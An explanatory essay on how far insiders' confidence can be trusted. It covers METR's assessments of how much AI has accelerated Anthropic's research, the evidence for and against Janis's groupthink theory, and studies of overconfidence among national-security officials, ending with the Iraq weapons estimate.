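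The intern goal is harder to score, because interns do everything from running a colleague's experiment to choosing their own. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found in October 2026 that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers there had seen "signs of life." Few companies expect interns to make contributions like that. The leading labs probably had an AI intern by the deadline under a modest definition, but not under a stricter one. OpenAI could have avoided this ambiguity by naming the tasks in advance.

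Unlike the other three, Zuckerberg's prediction was about his company's position, and it failed even though AI advanced quickly that year. Four predictions are far too few to show that lab leaders are badly calibrated. They are also an unfair sample, because people remember and repeat the boldest predictions, and one dramatic miss would get more attention than ten cautious predictions that came true.

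### How productive people feel

People can misjudge how AI affects even their own daily work. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced software developers complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterward, they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

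Outsiders did no better in this case. Economists whom METR asked beforehand predicted that AI would save 39% of the developers' time, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. Outsiders have underestimated how well AI would do on tests, but they have overestimated how much it would help people who were already good at their jobs.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because the developers used tools from early 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) gives newer estimates: developers from the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers needed 4% less, although both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR thought the real savings were probably larger, since many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Joel Becker, who led the 2025 trial, has since told Sky News that AI tools are probably "meaningfully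 speeding up" people who build AI, and that he had stopped paying into a pension, as reported in *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*.

The trial is still a reason to be cautious about relying on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. METR repeated this warning when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, question framing and coarse answer choices. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no."

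The survey covered 16 people, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Suppose that a company picks 16 employees at random and none of them has seen a model do a researcher's job. If 17% of all employees had seen it, the chance of missing every one of them would still be

0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05,

so the survey could miss something that about one employee in six had noticed. METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because other evidence that had come in since the model's release, including METR's own tests, showed that it could not do this kind of research.

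Later staff surveys produced much more dramatic figures. Redwood Research, a safety research group, responded to a survey about Anthropic's Mythos model in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* by asking what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it. A commenter on the post pointed out a deeper problem, that AI changes what work people do. Suppose an engineer has AI write fifty small tools that would have taken her a month by hand. She may feel that she has saved a month, but without AI she would have written two of them and not missed the rest.

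Counting output avoids relying on impressions but raises similar questions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the code is as good and as concise as before, this implies researchers have become more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree.

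In a simple version of such an argument, research output equals the square root of the amount of code times the square root of everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting them. If code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. But if AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, useful code rises only fourfold and output doubles. If it takes four times as many lines, output rises by a factor of only about 1.4. The eightfold figure is therefore compatible with either large or modest gains in research.

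### How much faster Anthropic has become

METR's November 2026 assessment focused on the models rather than on Anthropic employees' impressions of their own work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on tests, computing power, hiring and use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. One member of the METR team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague with no such conflict checked their work.

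For its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests into one number. METR compared how fast the index had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Measure | Times the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Index of Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
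| Index including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second row shows that choices in the analysis matter at least as much, and Brinsa notes that METR found most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR could not be sure why the figure fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent improvement look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

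Anthropic's staff gave a much higher number. In informal polls on Slack, the company's internal chat system, they reported on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. But the staff could be right about their work even if METR is right about the models. Suppose that half of the time needed to produce a better model goes into work that AI speeds up twelvefold, and the other half goes into waiting for training runs that AI cannot shorten. A project that used to take 100 days then takes

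50/12 + 50 ≈ 54 days,

so the company moves about 1.85 times as fast. No further speedup of the first half, however large, could make it more than twice as fast. Employees who judge their company's progress by how quickly they now write code will overestimate it, without being wrong about the code.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI currently accounts for about 80% of it and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. One employee named hiring as probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI, and co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much." So the people with the most access still could not answer one of the most important questions about their own lab. This counts against the idea that being inside removes the uncertainty, but it also suggests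 that the staff are not all repeating a company line.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If that is right, Anthropic's staff have good reason to expect rapid progress soon, and the outsiders who expect little change are the ones ignoring evidence.

### An error in the other direction

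METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much AI had sped up the company's research. The report put the effect at less than a factor of two, and Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. A company that was carried away by its own success, or wanted to impress investors, would probably have overstated the effect.

The understatement was small, however, and the two organizations were not measuring quite the same thing. Anthropic's statement compared its research with what it would have been without AI. METR's main estimate compares the company's progress with its own past. If Anthropic is now moving at twice its earlier rate, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would be moving at 1.2 times the earlier rate. AI has therefore made it

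2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is still below two. This is only a rough reading of METR's guess. It leaves out any help that AI was already giving in the earlier period, which would raise the figure.

The low figure doesn't show that Anthropic is modest, either, because a number just below two was convenient for the company. Anthropic had an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration, and METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed it. An organization can have reasons to exaggerate its progress to investors and play it down to regulators and safety reviewers. Statements made where neither incentive is strong are better evidence of what insiders believe, but they are hard to find.

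METR's figures are limited because they mostly concern well-specified tasks with clear answers, and some of the tests are becoming too easy to separate the best models. METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models. It had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety research and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that part midway. Because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgment, which METR describes as uncertain. It wrote that much of the evidence it was not allowed to publish had several plausible interpretations.

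The assessment also covers only one company. Anthropic's staff could learn from it that they are moving twice as fast as before, but not whether OpenAI or Google has sped up more.

### Evidence that would settle it

A lab could show how well its staff forecast by having them write down dated predictions with probabilities, and giving sealed copies to an outsider to open when they come due. It would need more than a handful. Suppose the staff are 80% sure of each prediction but are right only 60% of the time. Out of 5 predictions, they should get 4 right and will typically get 3, which could easily be bad luck. Out of 25, they should get 20 right, give or take about

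√(25 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 2,

and will typically get 15, which is hard to blame on luck. The predictions would have to be reasonably independent, unlike the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament. Anthropic already makes internal forecasts, and it could release the old ones once they no longer help its competitors.

To test whether employees become confident because of what they learn or were already confident when they joined, a lab could ask people what they expect from AI when they accept a job, before they have seen anything confidential, and ask again after a year. If their answers barely change, the staff's agreement mostly reflects who joined. If their expectations rise, and do so more among researchers who use unreleased models than among accountants hired in the same month, that is good evidence that the researchers are learning something. The August survey covered every department,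 so Anthropic could make part of this comparison with answers it already has. It could also compare employees who own many shares with those who own few, although employees with more shares have usually been there longer.

Forecasts from outside reviewers would offer a cleaner test. METR's team, which had neither the staff's shares nor their reasons for joining, was at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and saw much of the same evidence. If reviewers recorded their forecasts before and after such a visit, the change would show how much inside information should move a reasonable outsider. A large shift toward the staff's view would support the claim that insiders are confident because they know more.

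To learn whether staff overrate their own lab, researchers would have to ask a different question at several labs at the same time, such as how likely their lab is to have the best model a year from now. The true chances cannot add up to more than 100%, so if the average answers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were 60%, 50% and 50%, researchers would know immediately that at least some of the staff were overconfident about their lab's position.

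## Does cohesion really cause bad decisions?

Janis thought that only a cohesive group could fall into groupthink. If he was right, a domineering leader or a stressful crisis should do more damage in a close-knit group than in a loose one. Researchers have tested this by making some laboratory groups more cohesive than others, and by scoring historical decisions to see what the bad ones had in common. The theory has been tested less often than its fame would suggest. In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, Turner and Pratkanis (1998) counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies from the theory's first 25 years.

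### Making a group cohesive

In *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Esser (1998) reviewed eleven laboratory studies, seven of which examined cohesion. Six of those seven used different methods to make some groups closer than others.

| How researchers varied cohesion | Effect of more cohesion |
|---|---|
| Put friends or strangers together | None |
| Offered a reward to the best group | None |
| Used established class teams or new groups | Less self-censorship |
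| Told members they would or would not get along | Less open disagreement, but only in groups also told to limit their discussion |
| Told members how well they matched | None at first, but more confidence when the researchers regrouped the results by how close members said they felt |
| Had members discuss what they shared and wear group labels | More confidence, less perceived risk, less self-censorship |

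The experiment with group labels came closest to supporting Janis. The researchers also threatened some groups by saying they would videotape the discussion and show it in training classes if the group did badly. Cohesive groups under threat made poor decisions, as Janis would have expected, but so did groups with neither cohesion nor a threat. In a follow-up experiment, threatened groups made better decisions when they had an excuse for possible failure. This suggests that threatened groups had been protecting their image, which fits the role Janis gave to self-esteem.

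Three of the seven studies found less self-censorship in cohesive groups, the opposite of what Janis predicted. People may find it easier to disagree with friends. Two careful reviews give opposite accounts of the result of one of these three studies, which followed teams of business students. Esser reports that closer teams discouraged dissent more, while *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) reports that cohesion had a positive effect on dissent. This disagreement is a sign of how loosely researchers have defined the theory's terms.

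Cohesion had a clearer effect on groups' confidence than on the quality of their decisions. In two experiments, the most cohesive groups were the most confident in their choices, but in one of the two, moderately cohesive groups made the best decisions. In Heath and Gonzalez's experiments, discussing a decision with others also had a clearer effect on confidence than on decision quality.

*Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision-Making* (Mullen et al., 1994) combined earlier experiments and found no significant overall effect of cohesion on the quality of decisions. Esser, who counts nine experiments, reports tentative evidence that cohesion may do harm in large groups whose members are held together by liking each other rather than by commitment to the task or pride in the group.

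These results may be weak evidence about strong cohesion. An hour with a group label is unlikely to create the bond Janis saw among presidential advisers, and a training video is a mild threat compared with a war. Aldag and Fuller noted in 1993 that the experiments had used only students. A defender of Janis can therefore argue that experiments have not yet tested his theory properly, but that leaves the theory dependent on historical cases.

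### What leaders and procedures do

How a group was led made a more consistent difference than how cohesive it was. Some experimenters trained leaders to press for one solution, and others put people with a strong need for power in charge. Groups with such leaders generally mentioned fewer facts and considered fewer solutions. *Testing the groupthink model* reports an experiment that measured all the symptoms of groupthink. Groups whose leaders promoted their own solution showed more symptoms and decided faster.

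In another study, when a directive leader announced a solution early, groups tended to accept it, but their members privately agreed with it less than members of other groups did. So they deferred to the leader but kept doubts that groupthink in Janis's sense would have weakened.

Aldag and Fuller object that the link between leadership and poor discussion is partly true by definition, because a leader who pushes one option and discourages talk about others will lead a group that considers few options. A finding that such groups make worse decisions would be more informative, but Turner and Pratkanis report that the experiments on cohesion and leadership style found no such harm. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a pushy leader narrows the discussion, but weak evidence that this makes the decision worse.

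Researchers have tested other conditions less. Of four studies of decision-making procedures, three gave some support to Janis. In one of those three, groups that had to decide unanimously made worse decisions than groups that could decide by majority. Only one study looked at insulation. The insulated groups considered fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions, but they also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often, neither of which fits the theory.

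In two experiments in the early 1990s, some participants were told that they would have to answer for their group's decision. This made groups slower to agree and less willing to take risks in the first experiment, and lowered members' estimates of their group's ability in the second.

### Scoring historical decisions

Janis helped to run one of the best-known tests. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, examined 19 crises that US presidents had faced since the Second World War. They scored each crisis for the seven decision-making flaws that Janis associated with groupthink, and outside experts rated how it had turned out for American interests and for international conflict. Crises with more flaws tended to turn out worse on both measures.

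This supports the last step in Janis's chain, from a poor process to a poor outcome, but it doesn't show what caused the poor process. The scores also depended on accounts by people who mostly knew how each crisis had ended. The sources seem to have been incomplete even for the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19.

Schafer and Crichlow (1996), in *Antecedents of groupthink*, used the same 19 crises to look for the causes. They found that five conditions went with faulty decision-making: no tradition of impartial leadership, no tradition of methodical procedures, overestimation of the group, closed-mindedness and pressure toward uniformity. Cohesion was not among them, and neither similarity among members nor a recent failure made a difference. In Janis's model, only the first two conditions are causes. The other three are his classes of symptoms, so their link to faulty decisions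 is little evidence of what starts the process.

The same pair later studied 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993, with 21 experts judging the outcomes. *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2002) reports that the situation a group faced had very little effect on outcomes, while the group's structure and how it handled information were both related to them. If that is right, stress matters less than Janis thought.

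In 1992 the psychologist Philip Tetlock and four colleagues published what Esser considers the most rigorous study of historical cases. Raters described ten decisions using a Q-sort, which involves ranking a fixed set of statements by how well each describes a case. They took the point of view of the people who had written books and articles about the decisions. The researchers then compared each description with the pattern expected from a perfect example of groupthink, and with the patterns for other kinds of good and bad decision-making.

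The method confirmed all seven of Janis's classifications, five as groupthink and two as careful decisions. It also classed Britain's appeasement of Nazi Germany as groupthink. Janis had suspected groupthink in two military rescue missions, for the crew of the ship Mayaguez in 1975 and the American hostages in Iran in 1980, but the method did not class either as groupthink. A bad result is poor evidence of groupthink because, according to the researchers, both groups had been mostly careful and both outcomes were still disappointing.

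Tetlock's team also estimated how strongly the steps in Janis's model were connected. Faults in structure and procedure were strongly linked to the drive for agreement, which led to the symptoms and to flawed decision-making. Cohesion and a stressful situation were only weakly linked to that drive. Ten cases are few for estimating so many connections, but the result agrees with the experiments.

The psychologist Clark McCauley reached a similar view of cohesion in 1989 after reviewing Janis's own case descriptions. He counted the missile crisis as two decisions because he thought Kennedy's advisers had agreed too quickly on a tough military response and then chosen the blockade with care. That gave him six groupthink decisions and two good ones. The group was cohesive in all eight cases, so cohesion could not explain why some decisions were good and others bad.

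The other six conditions did not separate the good decisions from the bad very well either. Aldag and Fuller counted how many of them McCauley had found in each case. The groupthink decisions had 21 of a possible 36, or 58%, and the good ones had 5 of 12, or 42%. Without Watergate, the only case with all six, the groupthink figure falls to 50%.

| Condition in Janis's model | Experiments | Historical cases |
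|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | No overall effect on decisions | Weak link, and equally present in good decisions |
| Leader who pushes an option | Narrower discussion | Went with poor process |
| No methodical procedures | Some support | Went with poor process |
| Insulation from outsiders | One study, with mixed results | One of McCauley's three best predictors |
| Similar members | Hardly tested | Predictive for McCauley, but not for Schafer and Crichlow |
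| Stress or threat | Mixed | Little effect |

### Politics instead of harmony

In a 1998 review, Stanford organizational researcher Roderick Kramer examined the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam, using oral histories and memoirs that Janis didn't have. He concluded that the advisers' wish to preserve group harmony had mattered less than Janis thought. In his account, Kennedy and Johnson judged their options mainly by the political consequences, and particularly wanted to avoid losses that would damage their reputations. Kennedy, for example, had attacked the Republicans over Castro in the 1960 campaign, so canceling an invasion plan he had inherited from them would have been awkward.

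If Kramer is right, a leader may approve a bad plan without being overconfident. He may see the risk clearly and accept it because saying no looks worse for him.

A defender of Janis can answer that political motives explain why Kennedy wanted the plan to work, but not why nobody corrected his belief that the exiles could escape to the mountains. A failed invasion was likely to hurt him more than a cancelled one, so even a president who cared only about his reputation needed to know the real odds. The two explanations can also be combined, since a president with political reasons to favor a plan may become the directive leader in Janis's model.

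The memoirs and oral histories Kramer used also came from people with reputations to protect. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered*, also published in 1998, still explains the Bay of Pigs and Watergate by group processes, attributing both to a "runaway norm" within the president's circle.

But these answers defend Janis's points about leadership and poor discussion better than his point about cohesion. McCauley had already found that in the same two decisions, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, some advisers agreed in public without being persuaded in private. Kramer's conclusion doesn't extend to Janis's other cases, such as Pearl Harbor and Watergate, but it weakens the Bay of Pigs case, from which the theory grew.

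### Do the symptoms belong together?

More broadly, Aldag and Fuller object that Janis and his followers mostly started with failures and then looked for groupthink. Like the studies of accidents, this method cannot show how often the same features occur in groups that succeed. It also invites hindsight bias. Aldag and Fuller cite an experiment in which people who learned that a group had failed inferred that it had worked badly. A historian who knows that an invasion failed may read a quiet meeting as self-censorship, but might have read the same meeting as efficient if the invasion had succeeded.

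Aldag and Fuller make a similar point about a study that coded 88 statements in the official report on the Challenger launch. Statements that fitted groupthink outnumbered those that did not by two to one, and their share rose during the last day before the launch. The coders took this as support for groupthink, but Aldag and Fuller reply that any group converges as it gets closer to a decision.

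Investigators can also redefine cohesion to suit a case. In 1974 the psychologist Bertram Raven studied twelve men around President Richard Nixon during Watergate and found that they were loyal to Nixon but not close to each other. Janis answered that the real decision-making group had only five members, who did get along at the time. He may have been right, but if investigators can choose a group's boundaries afterward, it is hard for any case to count against the theory.

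Janis's theory also implies that the eight symptoms should occur together, because they have the same cause. Esser reports that when researchers gave questionnaires about the symptoms to 197 people, the answers fell into four clusters. In a commercial questionnaire used in management training, even the answers to the five questions about a single symptom were often inconsistent with each other.

Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, tested this by asking 108 employees in 30 teams at five large corporations about a crisis their team had faced in the past year. The six symptoms they measured split into two sets with opposite effects. The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

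| Set of symptoms | With flawed decision-making | With reported performance |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure on dissenters, rationalization, self-censorship | 0.44 | −0.19 (not significant) |
| Belief in the group's morality, illusions of unanimity and invulnerability | −0.41 | 0.47 |

So teams that felt united and invulnerable reported better decisions and better results. This would be surprising if such feelings were simply overconfidence that leads to failure. But the teams also rated their own performance, and a team that thinks itself invulnerable will probably think it handled its last crisis well. Choi and Kim tried to reduce this problem by comparing the answers of one half of each team with those of the other half, but that does not help if the whole team shares a flattering view of itself. A team that came through a crisis well may also remember having been more united than it was. Choi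 and Kim treat the split as tentative, partly because answers to the second set of questions were not very consistent with each other.

In a 2022 article for the British Psychological Society, Aldag was harsher than he and Fuller had been in 1993. He cited a 2000 experiment in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Two held up, and seven of the other results were statistically significant in the opposite direction. If Park used the usual 5% threshold, chance alone should produce about one significant result among 23, so two confirmations are hardly better than chance. Seven reversals are harder to attribute to chance, although the predictions were related and may have failed together. Park concluded that Janis was "only partially correct". Aldag thinks the theory survives because its stories are so good.

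### Tests since 2015

Newer studies have not supported the link between cohesion and bad decisions, but none of them is a strong test of it. *In no uncertain terms* (Ritter, Pritz and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which people in groups of six had to find out by trial and error which of four options paid best. In some groups, each person earned three cents extra for every other member who chose the same option. The bonus made no difference to whether groups found the best option. The researchers suspect that the task was too easy, since the best option was worth 720 cents over the whole game and the next best only 270.

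The two experiments had 18 and 16 groups. A study with nine groups per condition has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. Paying people to make the same choice is also different from making them feel attached to each other.

Riskin, Riskin and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Rudeness on NICU Medical Teams*, found that 24 teams from neonatal intensive care units did not lean toward groupthink. The researchers had expected them to, because such teams are small, work closely and face life-threatening emergencies. Three pediatricians watched videos of the teams treating a critically ill premature baby in a simulation, and rated each team for groupthink and for its opposite, polythink. In polythink, a term Mintz and Wayne apply to presidents' advisers in *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite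 Group Decision-Making*, members have so many conflicting views that they struggle to decide. Rude comments from an outside expert, which the researchers regarded as a social threat, made no difference. The study did not include less cohesive teams for comparison.

Government officials did not fit the theory any better. For *Tell It Like It Is* (2016), Kelman, Sanders and Pandit interviewed 20 heads of US federal organizations just below cabinet level. Experts had nominated ten of them as outstanding, and the researchers chose the other ten at random. Both groups described making important decisions in much the way Janis recommended. The outstanding executives put more value on being decisive, and Kelman and colleagues suggest that too much analysis may be at least as great a danger in government as groupthink. But executives have good reason to make their own decisions sound careful, and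 an agency head might not know which doubts the staff had kept quiet.

### Symptoms without cohesion

In his 2005 article *So Right It's Wrong*, the psychologist Robert Baron offered a different explanation for the failed experiments. He accepted that researchers had found little support for cohesion and Janis's other conditions, but argued that Janis had been right about the symptoms. People silence themselves, press others to conform and overestimate how much everyone agrees in all sorts of groups, including ones that have only just met. If so, experimenters who compared cohesive groups with loose ones found little difference because both had the symptoms.

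Baron proposed three conditions to replace Janis's: members identify with the group, can tell which view it favors, and doubt their own ability to judge the question. None of these requires friendship or a crisis. Because of the third condition, a very confident group can consist of people who are individually unsure and rely on each other's apparent certainty.

His account fits much of the research on conformity and would explain why groupthink seems familiar to people who have never been involved in a foreign-policy crisis. But the more common the symptoms are, the less we can infer from them about any particular decision. Suppose one decision in five is bad, and 80% of the groups that decide badly show the symptoms. If 20% of the groups that decide well also show them, finding the symptoms raises the chance that a decision is bad from 20% to 50%. If 70% of those groups show them, the chance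 rises only to 22%.

Baron's version is also harder to refute, because if close and loose groups behave alike, it could mean that both had groupthink or that neither did. To find out which, researchers would have to vary the conditions Baron proposes, for example by giving some members good reason to trust their own judgment, and then check whether the symptoms decrease and the decisions improve.

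### Using the theory elsewhere

The findings on leadership and procedure are the safest to apply to a company or government agency, because experiments and historical studies broadly agree on them. They are also relatively easy to check. An investigator reviewing how an AI lab made a release decision can ask whether the chief executive announced a preference before the meeting, how many alternatives the group discussed, and whether it had to follow a set procedure. Emails and minutes may record the answers, which don't depend on anyone's memory of how the group felt.

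A lab's closeness or sense of mission doesn't show that it decides badly. In the experiments, the slight evidence of harm came from groups whose members liked each other, not from groups committed to a task. Closeness may still make staff more confident in their decisions without improving those decisions, but the evidence for this is two small experiments with students. Finding symptoms from Janis's list isn't enough either, because they don't reliably occur together and some may be just as common in groups that succeed.

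A lab or state AI program that expects a great success also differs from the frightened groups Janis had in mind. The Dutch political scientist Paul 't Hart, who studied the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran, called the more hopeful pattern collective overoptimism. He argued that officials in that affair had complied in advance with what they thought the president wanted, and that ties to the leader mattered more than ties among members. He and his colleagues expected accountability to restrain a frightened group but not an overoptimistic one, whose members do not expect to have to answer for a failure.

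## How overconfident are national-security agencies, and about what?

Military officers, diplomats and intelligence analysts are far too sure of their quick judgments about world affairs. The best evidence is Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), for which he collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 officials of more than forty NATO allies and partners.

### Sixty thousand judgments

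The officials, about a quarter of them civilians, were students at four military colleges, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. Officers normally need a degree from such a college when they become colonels. In most classes more than 90% of students took part, so the results aren't limited to people who like this kind of test.

Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true. Most were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Others were predictions, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

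Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time. When officials said they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Some officials answered using US intelligence agencies' terms, and 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

Friedman scored each judgment by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. This is a Brier score, and lower is better. An official who says 90% about statements that are true 57% of the time gets an average score of

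0.57 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.43 × (0 − 0.9)² ≈ 0.35.

Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25, and lower scores are better. The average official scored 0.280, and 68% of the officials would have done better by always answering 50%. The statements they thought likelier were true more often, so they did know something, but the penalty for their confident mistakes outweighed the benefit of that knowledge.

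In Moore and Healy's terms, the officials were overprecise. Friedman asked them about the world, not about their own abilities or their agencies' prospects, so the study is not evidence that they overrate either.

It also doesn't show that working for a government agency makes people overconfident, because the general public has the same bias. Friedman compared the officials with 775 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who took the same survey as one National War College class. The table also includes the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament open to volunteers.

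| Stated chance | True for officials | True for online recruits | True for tournament forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The tournament forecasters did better, but they answered different questions and had time to look into them. In Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), Friedman says officials are like many of us in that "we tend to think we know more than we really do". Surprisingly, careers spent on these subjects had not corrected this tendency.

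The survey may make officials look more overconfident than they are at work. They answered alone and by intuition, and a quiz with many surprising facts will make almost anyone look overconfident. Research on written intelligence has had mixed results. Friedman cites a study by Mandel and Barnes that found 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit to be underconfident. Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgments in formal US estimates about the spread of nuclear weapons and found that the early ones were quite overconfident but that the judgments improved over time. An agency's procedures may therefore correct its analysts' intuitions, or even overcorrect them.

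### A lean toward yes

The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement was true, even when other officials were shown the opposite statement. Friedman tested this by giving half of a class one version of a question and the other half its opposite. For example, one half estimated the chance that the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions they added up to 110% on average, and they exceeded 100% for 244 of them.

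That is an average lean of about five percentage points per answer, much smaller than the gap between 90% and 57%. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false. If so, officials will tend to guess too high both when they estimate the chance that an operation will succeed and when they estimate the chance that a rival is building a secret weapon. Friedman thinks this may help explain why both sides in a war often expect to win and why governments exaggerate threats.

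A lesson that took two minutes on average reduced the officials' overconfidence. Friedman randomly chose 689 of them to read about a page showing that earlier classes had been overconfident and that nearly everyone would have scored better by being less certain. Those who read it scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who had not (lower is better). Almost all of the improvement came from being more cautious rather than knowing more. The trained officials still did worse on average than if they had answered 50% to every question. Friedman surveyed them only once, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

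### Confidence and attack

Overconfidence is more dangerous if it changes what people do. Dominic Johnson and colleagues tested whether it does in *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), an experiment in which 200 volunteers led imaginary countries in a dispute over diamonds. Before playing, each predicted their rank among the 200. Accurate predictions would have averaged about 100th, but players who went on to make unprovoked attacks had predicted 60th on average, and those who avoided war had predicted 75th. Players in general ranked themselves too high, attackers more so, and those who expected to do best tended to finish worst.

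The experiment doesn't prove that confidence caused the attacks. Johnson and colleagues measured the players' confidence but did not vary it, and a competitive person may both expect to win and like attacking. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more, so some other difference between the sexes may also have contributed. The volunteers were not officials, had no advisers to restrain them, and risked no real soldiers.

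Whether overconfidence helps a state also depends on the conditions under which states compete. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (2011), by Johnson and two other researchers, describes a computer model in which overconfident states gradually replaced states that judged their strength correctly. The overconfident states attacked more often and won resources from weak neighbors, while the accurate states passed up wars they would probably have won. This is one reason overconfidence might survive among governments even if it often leads them into disaster.

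### The estimate of Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies reported that Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons" and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded the following March. American inspectors then searched the country, found no stockpiles, and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

The agencies made their judgment in a National Intelligence Estimate, which is supposed to give their joint view. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), such estimates typically take three to six months. This one took less than three weeks because senators wanted it before Congress voted on the war. The officials in charge did not show the draft to outside experts. One of them told the committee that outsiders would have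 been "an amen chorus" because nobody held a different view.

Most of what the analysts knew about Iraq's weapons dated from before the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had run large weapons programs and had lied about them to United Nations inspectors. The inspectors left in 1998, and the agencies lost their best source. After that, analysts depended on satellite pictures of suspect buildings, scattered reports that Iraq was buying equipment with both civilian and military uses, and a few informants. Most of the reports of mobile biological-weapons laboratories came from one Iraqi exile, code-named Curveball, who had made his story up.

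The most important evidence for an Iraqi nuclear program was an order for aluminum tubes. When George W. Bush took office, the agencies agreed that Iraq had not resumed its nuclear program, according to a New York Times investigation. In early 2001 they learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 tubes from Hong Kong, made of a very hard alloy that might suit centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs. The CIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges. Experts at the Department of Energy, which runs the government's nuclear laboratories, thought they were more likely for artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with them.

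The Energy Department was right about the tubes. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the Senate committee criticized the CIA for wrongly claiming that the tubes' dimensions matched a published centrifuge design from the 1950s, and for misleading and partly incorrect first reports on tests of similar tubes.

Anyone who read the whole classified estimate could see that the agencies disagreed. The State Department's bureau wrote that the evidence did not make "a compelling case" that Iraq had renewed its nuclear program. In a footnote, Air Force intelligence disputed the other agencies' view that Iraq's small drones were probably meant to spread biological weapons. It considered this possible but other uses more likely.

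These dissents were narrower than they look in hindsight. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The State Department's bureau thought the evidence was insufficient but did not conclude that there was no program. The public saw even less disagreement. In the unclassified version, the CIA mentioned that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that these specialists included the government's own centrifuge experts.

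The Senate committee found that most of the main judgments in the estimate on Iraq's weapons either overstated the intelligence or had no support in it. It considered the analysts' suspicions understandable given how Iraq had behaved, but they had presented those suspicions as facts. The analysts did admit some uncertainty, but mostly about whether Iraq was doing more than they had estimated. They wrote that they were probably seeing only a portion of Iraq's weapons work. They did not add that they might be seeing little of it because Iraq was doing little.

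### Was it groupthink?

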